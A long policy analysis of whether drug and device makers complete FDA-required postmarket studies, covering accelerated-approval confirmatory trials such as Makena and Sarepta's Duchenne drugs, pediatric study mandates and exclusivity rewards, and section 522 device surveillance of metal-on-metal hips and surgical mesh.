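Companies do not seem to hold prices down while the evidence is incomplete. NPR's *5 things to know about the FDA's flawed approach* (2022) reported an analysis by the discount website GoodRx that found accelerated-approval drugs had 26% more price increases over ten years than other medicines. This figure does not measure the size of the increases.

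Insurers can change a company's incentives by refusing to pay for its drug. In 2022 Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older Americans, limited its coverage of Aduhelm to patients in certain clinical trials. Few patients could have paid the initial price of $56,000 a year themselves. Medicare's decision probably did more to end sales than any threat from FDA, which had not withdrawn its approval when the company gave up on the drug.

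### How many trials run late

HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined all 278 accelerated approvals that FDA's drug center granted from 1992 through 2021. By May 2022, companies had completed the confirmatory trials for 139, in an average of 48 months. FDA or the companies had withdrawn another 35. The remaining 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

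Many of the 104 were new, since FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021. A group from the drug company Amgen looked at similar figures in 2022 and argued that the pathway was working as intended, because about half of the drugs later received full approval.

The inspector general's 34% figure measures how much of the current backlog is overdue, so it leaves out trials that companies finished late. A 2023 study by Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues included those trials. It looked at 177 confirmatory trials for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021 and found that 54% had missed their due date. This figure is the better guide to how often companies finish their trials on time.

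From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs that account for the 35 approvals with overdue confirmatory trials. Managed Healthcare Executive's *OIG* puts Medicaid's share at nearly $3.6 billion. The $18 billion was not necessarily wasted, because some of these drugs may prove to work. It also appears to include money spent before the trials became overdue.

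A completed confirmatory trial can meet the FDA's requirement and still leave it partly unclear whether patients live longer or better. In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), Ariadna Tibau Martorell, who led a study of 102 accelerated cancer approvals that were converted to full approval, said that most confirmatory trials still rely on surrogate endpoints, many of them unvalidated.

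The inspector general's 2025 review examined how FDA granted 24 of the approvals. It found serious concerns with three: Aduhelm, the preterm-birth drug Makena and the muscular dystrophy drug Exondys. FDA approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. For Aduhelm and Exondys, it also relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan, which makes a chance result easier to mistake for a real one. The inspector general picked ten of the 24 drugs after interviewees had raised concerns about them and chose only the other 14 at random, so the one-in-eight rate of serious concerns can't be applied to all the approvals.

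### Makena: a failed trial and a four-year exit

FDA approved Makena in 2011 to reduce the risk of preterm birth in women who had previously given birth preterm. The approval relied on a surrogate, a reduction in births before a particular week of pregnancy. FDA's reviewers had doubted both the surrogate and the single trial behind it, and the agency at first told the company to run more trials. The reviewers changed their minds after two more rounds of review, in part because the company promised a confirmatory trial.

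That trial finished in 2019, 64 months overdue, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. It found no benefit to patients and no effect even on the surrogate used to approve the drug. An advisory committee then voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The company refused to withdraw the drug voluntarily, arguing that women at risk had no alternative and that the question needed more study.

In October 2020 FDA announced that it intended to withdraw the approval, and the company requested a hearing. At the hearing two years later, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug this time. In January 2023 the presiding officer sent FDA's commissioner and chief scientist her recommendations in Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*. That April, FDA announced that the two officials had made the final decision to withdraw the approval, and that nobody could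 lawfully sell Makena or its generic versions from that day.

Makena's late trial caused more delay than its slow withdrawal, though critics of the case tend to focus on the withdrawal. If the company had finished the trial on schedule with the same result, FDA would have had that result more than five years sooner. The withdrawal took about four years after the trial ended, so a faster hearing would have removed less than half of the delay.

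### Exondys: a required study that may not settle the question

Exondys treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Its surrogate is dystrophin, a protein these patients lack. In 2016 FDA's review team concluded that the increase in dystrophin was too small to predict a benefit, and outside advisers voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was insufficient. The director of FDA's drug center overruled the team. She argued in part that without approval the company, Sarepta, would run out of money to study Exondys and similar drugs. FDA's commissioner upheld her decision.

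Sarepta was due to finish the required trial of Exondys in 2021. In 2024, eight years after the drug's approval, the inspector general found that the trial was still delayed. Exondys remained on sale in late 2025.

The trial also has a design problem. BioPharma Dive reported in November 2025 that FDA required Sarepta to test only whether higher doses work better, not whether the drug slows the disease at all. Better results at higher doses would be good evidence that the drug works, but equal results could mean that it works at every dose or at none.

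Meanwhile, the approval became a precedent. Between 2019 and 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to three more Duchenne drugs based on the same surrogate endpoint, two of them from Sarepta. One FDA reviewer did not think the evidence clearly met the standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

Sarepta's two later drugs, Vyondys and Amondys, did get a placebo-controlled trial, Essence, which took nine years. Less than a year before the results, Sarepta changed the main measure from a six-minute walking test to the speed of climbing four steps, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The company considered the new measure more sensitive. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that neither drug had shown a statistically significant benefit on the new measure after 96 weeks.

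Sarepta blamed the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), a patient group, the company reported that 43% of the affected participants had missed consecutive doses, and that the drugs appeared to slow the disease once those participants were left out. Missed doses could well hide a real effect. But a company that looks for a favorable subgroup after a trial fails will often find one by chance, so the result needs another trial to confirm it.

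The failure of Sarepta's Essence trial has not ended sales. Sarepta said that by completing the trial it had "met our primary post-marketing obligation". It did run the required trial, but the purpose was to confirm a clinical benefit, and the trial did not do that. Sarepta's chief executive said FDA had told the company it would seek withdrawal only if "no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit." If he described FDA's position correctly, the agency had given up much of its leverage before the trial finished, because few trials fail so badly that no analysis of them looks favorable.

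In June 2026 FDA agreed to review Sarepta's applications for full approval of both drugs, with a decision due by February 28, 2027, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026). A precedent for full approval is Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, which FDA fully approved in June 2024 even though it had failed its confirmatory trial, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. Sarepta's four Duchenne products brought in nearly $2 billion in 2024.

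### The December 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules on December 29, 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug.

The first change is probably the most useful. Before approval, the company is still waiting to sell its drug and patients can often get it only by joining a trial, so both have a reason to cooperate. FDA has since issued guidance under which a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and shows progress toward finishing on time. A company must justify any exemption.

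FDA is not required to use most of these powers, as NPR's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) pointed out. The law did require FDA to set up an internal council to make its decisions more consistent, but the council's report on its work in 2023 was one page long. The HHS inspector general (OIG) recommended that FDA define which applications must go to the council. FDA disagreed, and OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

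FDA granted 70 accelerated approvals at the peak in 2020 and 2021 combined, but only about 55 in the next three and a half years, based on the total of 333 in FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). The requirement to start trials early may have contributed, but the decline seems to have begun too soon for the reform to explain all of it, because FDA granted only 29 in 2022 and 2023 combined.

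Withdrawals did not increase after the reform either. FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, includes 14 withdrawals from 2021 and 2022 and nine from January 2023 to November 2024. The median time from approval to withdrawal fell from about four years before the reform to three years after it. This is weak evidence of faster action, because there were only nine withdrawals after the reform and most of the earlier approvals date from a different period.

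FDA used its new procedure to withdraw the blood-cancer drug Pepaxto in February 2024, three years after approving it. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, considered this a relatively easy decision, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA’s accelerated drug approval process*.

The fastest recent withdrawal, of Zepzelca, had the company's agreement. FDA had approved the drug in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumors. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose combined with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on chemotherapy.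 Fewer patients had serious side effects on Zepzelca, 35% compared with 64% on chemotherapy.

Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced these results on June 12, 2026, said in August that it would ask FDA to remove the use from the label, and lost the approval on September 30. The withdrawal took less than four months, compared with about four years for Makena. But Jazz did not contest the decision, and it could still sell Zepzelca for another lung-cancer use that FDA had approved in October 2025. The case shows that an approved use can end quickly after a failed trial if the company cooperates, but that was already possible before 2022. Vyondys and Amondys will be a harder test because Sarepta disputes what its trial means.

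Doctors sometimes act on bad trial results before FDA does. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on cancer drugs that lost one approved use but stayed on the market for another. Their use fell after the negative trial result, so a finished trial can protect patients even when the formal withdrawal is slow.

### Does the threat of withdrawal make companies faster?

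Only accelerated approval depends on what the required study finds. FDA can bar a drug from sale if the company neglects a required safety study, but by late 2018 it had never done so. In FDA's fiscal 2024 figures, confirmatory trials ran late less often than other required studies, as would be expected if the threat of losing approval makes companies faster.

| Legal basis | Off schedule, all open studies | Off schedule, leaving out pending studies | Conventional drugs only | Biologics only |
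|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 19 of 113 (17%) | 19 of 81 (23%) | 10 of 65 (15%) | 9 of 48 (19%) |
| Safety, section 505(o)(3) | 218 of 885 (25%) | 218 of 551 (40%) | 170 of 648 (26%) | 48 of 237 (20%) |
| Pediatric | 252 of 620 (41%) | 252 of 384 (66%) | 235 of 476 (49%) | 17 of 144 (12%) |

The last two columns include pending studies. Biologics are products made from living things, such as antibodies.

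Excluding pending studies widens the gap, so FDA's treatment of them does not create it. FDA's exception for extended pediatric deadlines does not create the gap either, because that exception makes pediatric studies look more punctual than they are.

A bigger problem is that these figures cover only open studies, so they leave out confirmatory trials that finished late and those that FDA dropped because the drug had left the market. This explains how only 17% of open trials can be off schedule even though Deshmukh and colleagues found that 54% of trials missed their due date. FDA publishes no comparable figure for safety or pediatric studies, so we can't tell from its report whether the gap would remain if finished and dropped studies were counted too.

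The biologics column is the strongest evidence that the threat isn't the main explanation. Makers of biologics face the same penalties as makers of conventional drugs, yet their confirmatory trials are late about as often as their safety studies and somewhat more often than their pediatric ones. Only nine of those confirmatory trials were late, so the exact percentage means little. Still, if the threat were strong enough to explain the overall pattern, its effect should appear among biologics too.

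Lateness also varies widely among trials that carry the same threat. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 93% of confirmatory trials outside cancer were late, compared with 54% of all trials. This is probably because tumors grow and patients die quickly in advanced cancer, while a disease such as Duchenne worsens over many years and has few patients to recruit.

Among conventional drugs, 15% of confirmatory trials were off schedule compared with 26% of safety studies, so the threat of losing approval may have some effect. Safety studies ordered without that threat can stall. FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. By fall 2025 the study had enrolled 21 (Hilzenrath 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to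 the drug, and liver damage was one of the harms the study was supposed to examine. But the confirmatory trial for Exondys also stalled, even though the drug's approval was supposedly at stake.

The 2022 reform should eventually allow a better comparison, because it changed the rules for confirmatory trials but not for safety studies. Completed trials have taken four years on average, so trials for drugs approved from 2023 onward should begin finishing in about 2027. If they run late less often than earlier trials for the same diseases, and safety studies show no similar improvement, the reform will deserve much of the credit.

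## Drug studies in children: orders compared with rewards

US law both orders drug companies to study their products in children and rewards them for doing so. Pediatric studies allow a good comparison of the two methods because both apply to the same companies and the same kind of research. The research was badly needed. In 1999 researchers reported that 81% of the products children used lacked enough information about their use in children, according to *Pediatric Research* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

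The reward came first, in 1997, when Congress offered extra market exclusivity to companies that ran pediatric studies. Congress renewed the offer in 2002 in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA). FDA meanwhile issued a rule requiring such studies, but a federal court struck it down in 2002 because the agency lacked the authority to issue it. Congress gave FDA that authority in 2003 through the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA).

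### Who may refuse, and what refusal costs

PREA applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, or for a new use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug. The company must study the drug in children, but only in those with the condition it plans to treat. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt, and FDA can waive the requirement if, for example, too few children have the disease for a trial to be practical. FDA can also defer the study until after it has approved the drug for adults, and most companies ask it to.

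A company that missed its deadline used to face limited consequences. FDA had to send it a noncompliance letter and publish the letter with the company's reply. The agency could also treat the drug as misbranded and go to court to seize it or stop its sale, but PREA ruled out fines and barred FDA from withdrawing approval over a missing pediatric study. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) describes a change Congress made on February 3, 2026, which lets the government seek penalties, including fines, if a company has shown a lack of due diligence. FDA must first send the letter, allow 45 days for a reply and review the reply. It still cannot withdraw the drug's approval over a missing study, which protects the adults who take the drug.

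Karst, a lawyer who has written about the pediatric rules since 2000, also describes how a company might avoid the required studies. PREA does not cover generic drugs, so a company could get approval for a generic copy of its own product, ask FDA to withdraw the original approval, and keep selling the drug under the same brand name. He knows of no company that has done this, and the copy would need its own supporting data. His underlying complaint is that the duty to study drugs in children applies regardless of a drug's profits, so an expensive study can make a good product worthless.

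Under the BPCA, FDA sends a company a written request describing the studies it wants, and the company has 180 days to accept or decline. If the company carries out the studies as requested, FDA grants six more months of exclusivity, which generally keeps generic versions off the market for that time. A company that declines forgoes only the extra exclusivity.

FDA grants the exclusivity whatever the studies find, even if the results are bad. The firm in the earlier numerical example would test its product if offered a reward of more than $15 million.

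### How many required studies companies finish

Pediatric studies run late more often than other required drug studies, and 41% of open pediatric studies were off schedule in fiscal 2024. Many drugs never face the requirement. Ian Liu and colleagues studied 323 new drugs that FDA approved from 2015 to 2021, in research Craven summarized in 2024. Of these, 124 (38%) were exempt because they treated rare diseases, and FDA waived the requirement for another 70 (22%). Companies had finished all the pediatric studies for 32 drugs (10%) by the time of approval. For the remaining 97 drugs (30%), companies still had to do 256 pediatric studies after approval.

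After a median of 5.6 years, companies had completed 71 of the 256 studies (28%). FDA had released them from 44 (17%), and 135 (53%) were still open. An open study was not necessarily late, because the typical one was not due until about five and a half years after approval.

McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed a larger group for longer. Of the 552 novel drugs that FDA's drug center approved from 2011 to 2023, 179 had pediatric studies outstanding at approval. After excluding 13 drugs that companies later discontinued, they tracked 338 studies through the end of 2024, using approval letters and current and archived copies of FDA's database.

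By then 222 of the studies had come due. Companies had completed 122 of them (55%), but only 54 (24%) by the original deadline. FDA had extended or replaced 126, moving the due date back by an average of 2.9 years. The 55% is compatible with Liu's 28% because McGonigle and colleagues left out studies not yet due and followed the rest for a median of 9.1 years. They estimate that companies finish 25% of required studies within five years of approval and 60% within ten, compared with planned rates of 44% and 92%. An earlier study using the same methods found a five-year rate of 27% for drugs approved from 2007 to 2014, so there is no sign of improvement.

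Some of the delay reflects how hard the research is. Companies completed 71% of the studies that measured how children's bodies handle a drug, but only 47% of the trials that tested whether it works. Timing probably matters too. Under a similar mandate in the European Union, studies planned for completion after a drug reached the market were 89% less likely to be finished than those planned for earlier, according to *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials*. Later studies may also be harder, so regulators' loss of leverage once a drug is on sale may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that American figures for studies due after approval make PREA look worse than it is, because they omit drugs whose makers finished their studies before approval.

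The 222 studies covered 117 drugs, and 64 of those (55%) had gained pediatric information on their labels by the end of 2024. For 45 of them, the change was a first approval for use in children. Twelve labels extended an existing approval to more ages, and seven warned that the drug had not proved safe and effective in children. New approvals took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label, and the warnings took 8.3. Companies have an obvious motive to delay bad news, but seven drugs are too few to show that they did. McGonigle and colleagues could not judge the quality of the studies because FDA publishes so little about their design.

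### What the reward produced, and its price

A 2007 GAO report gives the fullest early count of how companies responded to the reward. From 2002 through 2005, FDA asked companies to study 214 drugs that still had patent protection or exclusivity. Companies agreed to study 173 of them (81%) and had finished studying 59 by the end of 2005. FDA ruled on 55 of those and granted exclusivity for 52. The studies led to label changes for 45 of the 52 (87%).

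Some of the findings were important. Five studies of the migraine drug sumatriptan failed to show that it was safe and effective in children, and reports from ordinary use included strokes and loss of vision. Children with one kind of tumor died sooner on the cancer drug irinotecan. Small children needed less of the arthritis drug leflunomide than doctors expected, and they needed twice the adult dose per pound of the epilepsy drug oxcarbazepine.

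Consumers paid more for the extension than companies spent on the trials, according to Healio (2018). *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) describes a study by Michael Sinha and colleagues of 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. Companies spent $4.9 billion on 141 trials with 20,240 children. The median cost was $36.4 million. Brennan gives this as the cost per trial, but it fits the total better as the cost per drug. For the 48 drugs with financial data, the median net return was $176 million, and Healio reports that the middle half of returns ran from $47 million to $404 million.

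The mismatch can be much larger for individual drugs. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) examined four products. Their makers spent an average of $39 million per drug on pediatric trials and took in an average of $309 million from the extra six months of exclusivity. Ruxolitinib's maker took in $741 million from those months, though the trials did not lead to the drug's approval for children. Only one of the four drugs gained such an approval. These revenues overstate what buyers lost, because patients who switched to a generic would still have paid for it.

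*What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a review of published studies, includes a direct estimate of the cost to buyers. A six-month extension for just three classes of drugs cost Utah's Medicaid program $2.2 million over 18 months, and the researchers projected a national cost of $430 million.

The reward also comes late, because the extra months begin only when a drug's existing protection ends. A company therefore gains nothing from them by finishing its studies early. FDA recommends submitting results at least 15 months before that protection expires, which gives companies a firm but distant deadline. FDA granted exclusivity for the four cancer drugs 11 to 13 years after first approving them.

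### Why the success rates are not comparable

GAO's finding that 87% of rewarded drugs got new labels covers only drugs whose makers had already finished the studies and earned exclusivity, while the 55% figure for drugs under orders includes drugs whose makers had not finished. The gap therefore doesn't show that rewards work better. In its 2011 report, GAO found that labels changed for all 130 products with completed and reviewed studies under either law, 80 under PREA and 50 under the BPCA. Since 2007 FDA has been able to add pediatric findings to labels without the company's consent, so a label change is not much evidence of a study's quality.

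Completion rates are not clearly higher under the reward either. By the end of 2005, companies had completed 28% of the 214 requests. Liu and colleagues found the same share for required studies, which they followed for longer. But some of the requests were reissues of ones FDA had sent before 2002, which gave companies a head start, and a single request can cover several studies.

Companies also choose which rewards to pursue. FDA had issued 394 requests by August 2010, and 320 of them followed a proposal from the company, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. Because most requests start with a company's proposal, a high acceptance rate is unsurprising.

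The reward is worth most to companies with profitable drugs. If generics would otherwise take 55% of a drug's use, as Sarpatwari and colleagues assume, six months of exclusivity is worth about 27.5% of annual sales. A company that spends $36.4 million on trials then needs roughly $132 million in annual sales to break even, ignoring the cost of making the drug. If sales are lower, the company would usually do better to decline the studies, however many children take the drug. Orders don't depend on sales, so they also cover less profitable drugs, whose makers have less motivation to finish the studies.

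The available evidence therefore cannot show whether an order or a reward would get more research out of the same company for the same drug. The reward is expensive, however, and its size depends more on adult sales than on what children need.

### Noncompliance letters

FDA's public letters to companies with late studies have done little to get those studies finished. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) followed 137 required studies of drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Companies fell behind on 65 of them, and FDA sent letters about nine. Two of the nine were later completed, and the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

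Most delays don't lead to a letter because of the rules on when FDA sends one. FDA can send a letter only after a study's final deadline, even if it has known for years that the study is behind. If the company asks for an extension in time, FDA sends a letter only if it refuses the request, and it grants about 70% of such requests.

FDA's public list, *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1)*, had 207 entries by August 2026. At least 32 record a fulfilled requirement, sometimes within months of the letter. Gilead and Genentech, for example, received letters about antiviral drugs in May 2024, and FDA marked the requirements as fulfilled that December. Companies plan more than five years for a typical pediatric study, so these letters can at most have sped up results that were nearly ready.

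Other companies seem to have learned that they can wait. Salix received four letters about its bowel drug Trulance between September 2020 and December 2024, and FDA granted it an extension three weeks after the last one. FDA recorded no response to at least 19 letters. The list shows one fulfilled requirement and one that FDA released and replaced among about 50 letters from 2019 through 2021, whereas at least a dozen letters from 2013 ended in fulfillment. FDA may have stopped keeping the list up to date, so the decline could be smaller than it appears. Many recipients are small specialty firms, whose sales probably depend little on their public reputation.

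Under the 2026 law, FDA must now send one of these letters before the government can seek a fine. FDA must also report any penalties to Congress each year, with the company's name and the amount. It sent about 15 letters in roughly the first six months, and by late August it had granted extensions after four of them.

### What the laws do together

Many companies have collected the reward for research they already had to do. Between September 2007 and June 2010, companies completed 51 studies under the BPCA's reward program alone, 151 under PREA's requirements alone and 71 under both, so more than half of the studies in the reward program were also compulsory. When Congress renewed the laws in 2007, it considered why it should reward companies for studies that FDA could require, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA’s Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children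 Are Safe*.

The best argument for rewards is that they can lead to research that orders don't cover. An order is limited to the use the company wants to market, so a drug for a cancer that only adults get might need no pediatric study, even if it could help children with a different tumor. FDA can ask for a study in those children through a written request. Congress has partly closed this gap by requiring pediatric research on some targeted cancer drugs submitted since August 2020. Requests can also cover drugs that are exempt from orders because they treat rare diseases.

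PREA is a fallback when a company declines the reward. FDA can refer the declined study to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that raises private money for research. If the foundation cannot pay for the study, FDA must consider ordering it under PREA. A company that accepts a request but never completes the studies must still do any that PREA required.

According to *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*, FDA reported that the two laws, together with a 2012 act that made companies plan pediatric studies earlier, had led to pediatric labeling for more than 600 products by 2016. That is a large change from 1999, though nobody can say how much of it either law would have achieved alone.

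Combining orders with rewards could cost less. In 2023 the FDA proposed to be more selective about granting exclusivity for studies that PREA already requires, and industry commenters warned that companies would do fewer studies. Sinha and colleagues suggested paying a fixed sum for each completed study, so that the reward would no longer depend on a drug's sales to adults.

A fixed payment could also help with older drugs, which neither law handles well. A company cannot earn more exclusivity on a drug that has none left, and GAO found in 2011 that no company had accepted a request to study such a drug since the 2007 renewal. The National Institutes of Health can fund those studies with public money. For newer drugs that companies decline to study, donations have not been enough. Of the 41 drugs that companies refused to study from 2002 through 2005, FDA referred nine to the foundation,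 which had funded none of them by the end of 2005. Studying six of the nine would have cost at least $43 million, and the foundation was raising about $1 million a year.

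## Surveillance studies of medical devices

FDA requires much more evidence for some medical devices than for others before they go on sale. The riskiest, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires evidence from the maker that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Far more devices go through a lighter procedure called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. In 2014 FDA approved about 25 devices and cleared more than 2,500, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2015).

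FDA has two ways to require a company to study a device after it goes on sale. When FDA approves a high-risk device, it can require a post-approval study, much as it attaches requirements to a new drug. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets FDA order a surveillance study of a cleared or approved device at any time. The device must meet at least one of four conditions: its failure would probably cause serious harm, it stays in the body for more than a year, it supports life outside a hospital or clinic, or many children will use it.

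FDA mostly uses section 522 for devices that it cleared on little evidence and later came to doubt. About 94% of the surveillance studies that GAO reviewed were of cleared devices. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Postmarket Surveillance Study Orders* (Iwaishi and Iwasaki, 2020) found that FDA issued these orders an average of nine years after first clearing the device, and that the longest gap was 36 years.

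An order must give FDA's reason for requiring the study. FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2022) calls defining the public health question the most important part of the decision. FDA staff also consider whether existing data could answer that question. The maker then has 30 days to submit a plan, FDA has 60 days to respond, and the study must start within 15 months of the order. FDA can't require a study longer than 36 months unless the maker agrees or the device is for children, though a patient may keep an implant for life.

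### What "inactive" means

The two types of study have very different records. GAO compared post-approval studies ordered since January 2007 with surveillance studies ordered since May 2008.

| Status in February 2015 | Post-approval studies (313) | Section 522 studies (392) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 62 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Ongoing, adequate progress | 182 (58%) | 21 (5%) |
| Ongoing, delayed | 43 (14%) | 19 (5%) |
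| Inactive | 26 (8%) | 344 (88%) |

The post-approval figures somewhat overstate progress, because "adequate progress" includes studies less than six months old that did not yet have an approved protocol. The section 522 figures are harder to interpret because "inactive" covers several different outcomes.

Some studies were inactive only because they had been merged into others. If FDA sent one company 22 orders for 22 models of hip, the company could cover them all in a single study, and FDA would list the other 21 as inactive. Companies merged 108 studies into 13 others. FDA withdrew 12 more because the maker had answered the question with public data. It terminated 95 that were no longer relevant, for example because the maker had changed the device's approved use. The remaining 129 were categorized as "other", which includes studies of devices that the maker had stopped selling or was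 redesigning.

Merging therefore explains less than a third of the inactive studies. Without the 108 merged studies, 284 remain. Companies had completed eight of these and answered 12 from public data, so FDA had an answer for 7%. Another 14% were ongoing, and the other 79% had stopped without an answer, at least for the time being.

Little had changed by April 2017, when Iwaishi and Iwasaki counted 394 studies. Companies had completed 15 of them (3.8%), another 41 (10.4%) were active, and 84% were inactive. Only one study had led to a recommended label change. Iwaishi and Iwasaki concluded that the orders had weeded out many devices but produced little clinical data.

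The table compares the two powers under different conditions, so it isn't a fair test of them. A company that has just won approval for a new heart valve has years of sales to protect, while a company that receives a section 522 order may have an old product with a bad reputation and many competitors. The section 522 figures also mostly reflect two episodes. About three-quarters of the 392 studies came from orders for orthopedic devices in 2011 (mainly metal-on-metal hips) and for surgical and gynecological devices in 2012 (mainly surgical mesh).

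### Metal-on-metal hips

A metal-on-metal hip implant has a metal ball that moves inside a metal cup. As the parts wear, they release cobalt and chromium particles that can damage bone and tissue. In May 2011, FDA ordered the makers to study harms to patients and measure the levels of both metals in patients' bodies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). RAJ Devices' *US FDA orders post-market surveillance for metal-on-metal hips* reported that FDA issued 145 such orders to 21 manufacturers.

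Most of the 21 companies appear to have left the business before the orders arrived, rather than because of them. Citeline's *FDA Orders Post-Market Studies On Metal-On-Metal Hips* described the recipients as "current and former" manufacturers, and FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that five companies were selling total hip replacements of this type at the time. All five had approved study plans when FDA tightened the rules for these hips in 2016, according to the trade publication ORTHOWORLD.

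Their studies did produce some knowledge. By December 2018, seven and a half years after the orders, FDA had interim results on patients and on more than 2,000 failed implants that surgeons had removed. Seven parts per billion of metal in the blood had served as a threshold for concern. The studies found that some patients above it had no symptoms and others below it had been harmed, so a low reading could not rule out a problem in people who still had the implants.

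The removed implants also showed more wear than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted. FDA has since helped develop tests that simulate more extreme loads. This shows what an open-ended study can add to a fixed test. However, removed implants are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often these hips fail.

An earlier FDA requirement, not the interim results, took the hips off the market. All makers had to stop selling them from May 2016 unless they won premarket approval, and FDA has approved no metal-on-metal total hip replacement since. It still allows two metal-on-metal resurfacing devices.

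### Surgical mesh

Surgeons used transvaginal mesh to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop from their normal position. The mesh is permanent and can wear through the surrounding tissue. After reports of severe pain and other complications, FDA began ordering studies in January 2012. By February 2013, it had issued 95 orders to 34 makers of prolapse mesh and 14 orders to seven makers of mini-slings, a smaller mesh device for urinary incontinence.

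Medtech Insight's *FDA Yanks Transvaginal Mesh From US Market* reports that most makers stopped selling prolapse mesh, while Boston Scientific and Coloplast kept selling it. The makers that stopped had faced other pressures besides the study orders. FDA had issued safety warnings in 2008 and 2011, and in 2014 it proposed to require premarket approval for prolapse mesh, a rule it made final in January 2016. According to GAO's figures, most surveillance studies were already inactive by early 2015, so at least some makers probably left before the new rule took effect. Nobody knows how many would have stayed if FDA had issued the warnings without ordering the studies.

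In April 2019 FDA rejected the two remaining companies' applications and ordered them to stop selling the mesh. FDA's device chief, Jeffrey Shuren, said the companies had not shown that the mesh was safe and effective in the long term, according to RAPS's *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh*. But FDA told both companies to keep following the women already enrolled in their studies.

The final results came in 2021 for Boston Scientific's two studies and in 2022 for Coloplast's. After 36 months, prolapse repair with mesh had been about as effective and safe as repair without it. FDA still considered the balance of benefit and risk unfavorable. Its advisers had said in 2019 that mesh should work better than ordinary repair because it carries additional risks.

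These results supported a ban that was already in force. Clear evidence that mesh worked better could have mattered more, because it would have given the companies grounds to apply again. FDA's timeline of its work on mesh lists no other final results for prolapse mesh, so 95 orders to 34 manufacturers seem to have produced three finished studies, from two of those manufacturers.

The mini-sling orders turned out better. FDA's advisers had said in 2011 that nobody had adequately shown mini-slings to be safe and effective. In April 2024 FDA reported that the completed studies had found them as effective as traditional slings over 36 months, with similar rates of complications and repeat surgery. Getting that answer took 12 years, and the orders may not have been needed, since FDA also found 30 randomized trials published between 2013 and 2023 that pointed to the same conclusion.

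### Leaving the market instead of doing the study

A company that receives a study order can often avoid the study by no longer selling the product. Suppose a cleared implant earns its maker $1 million a year and would sell for five more years, while the study would cost $8 million. The maker will stop selling the implant even if it is certain the implant is safe. If the implant earned $20 million a year, the maker would pay for the study even if it had some doubts. Study orders therefore lead makers to withdraw products with low sales as well as products they distrust, and outsiders can't tell why a particular product was withdrawn.

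If prolapse mesh works no better than ordinary surgery and adds a risk of its own, future patients were better off once companies stopped selling it, whatever their reasons. But FDA could have achieved this by requiring premarket approval, as it eventually did. The distinctive purpose of a study order is to produce knowledge, and most of the mesh orders failed to do so.

FDA officials told GAO that a company that has stopped selling a device has to do the study only if it resumes sales. This most hurts patients who already have the implant, because they can't return it and need to know how often it fails and whether to have it removed.

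In its 2019 mesh decision, FDA kept two companies working on studies of products they could no longer sell, which shows that a study doesn't have to end when a product leaves the market. It helped that both companies had already enrolled patients. To cover a company that leaves before its study begins, a similar rule would have to base the duty on the number of devices implanted. That would also remove much of the incentive to leave, since the company would have to do the study either way.

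### The quality of finished studies

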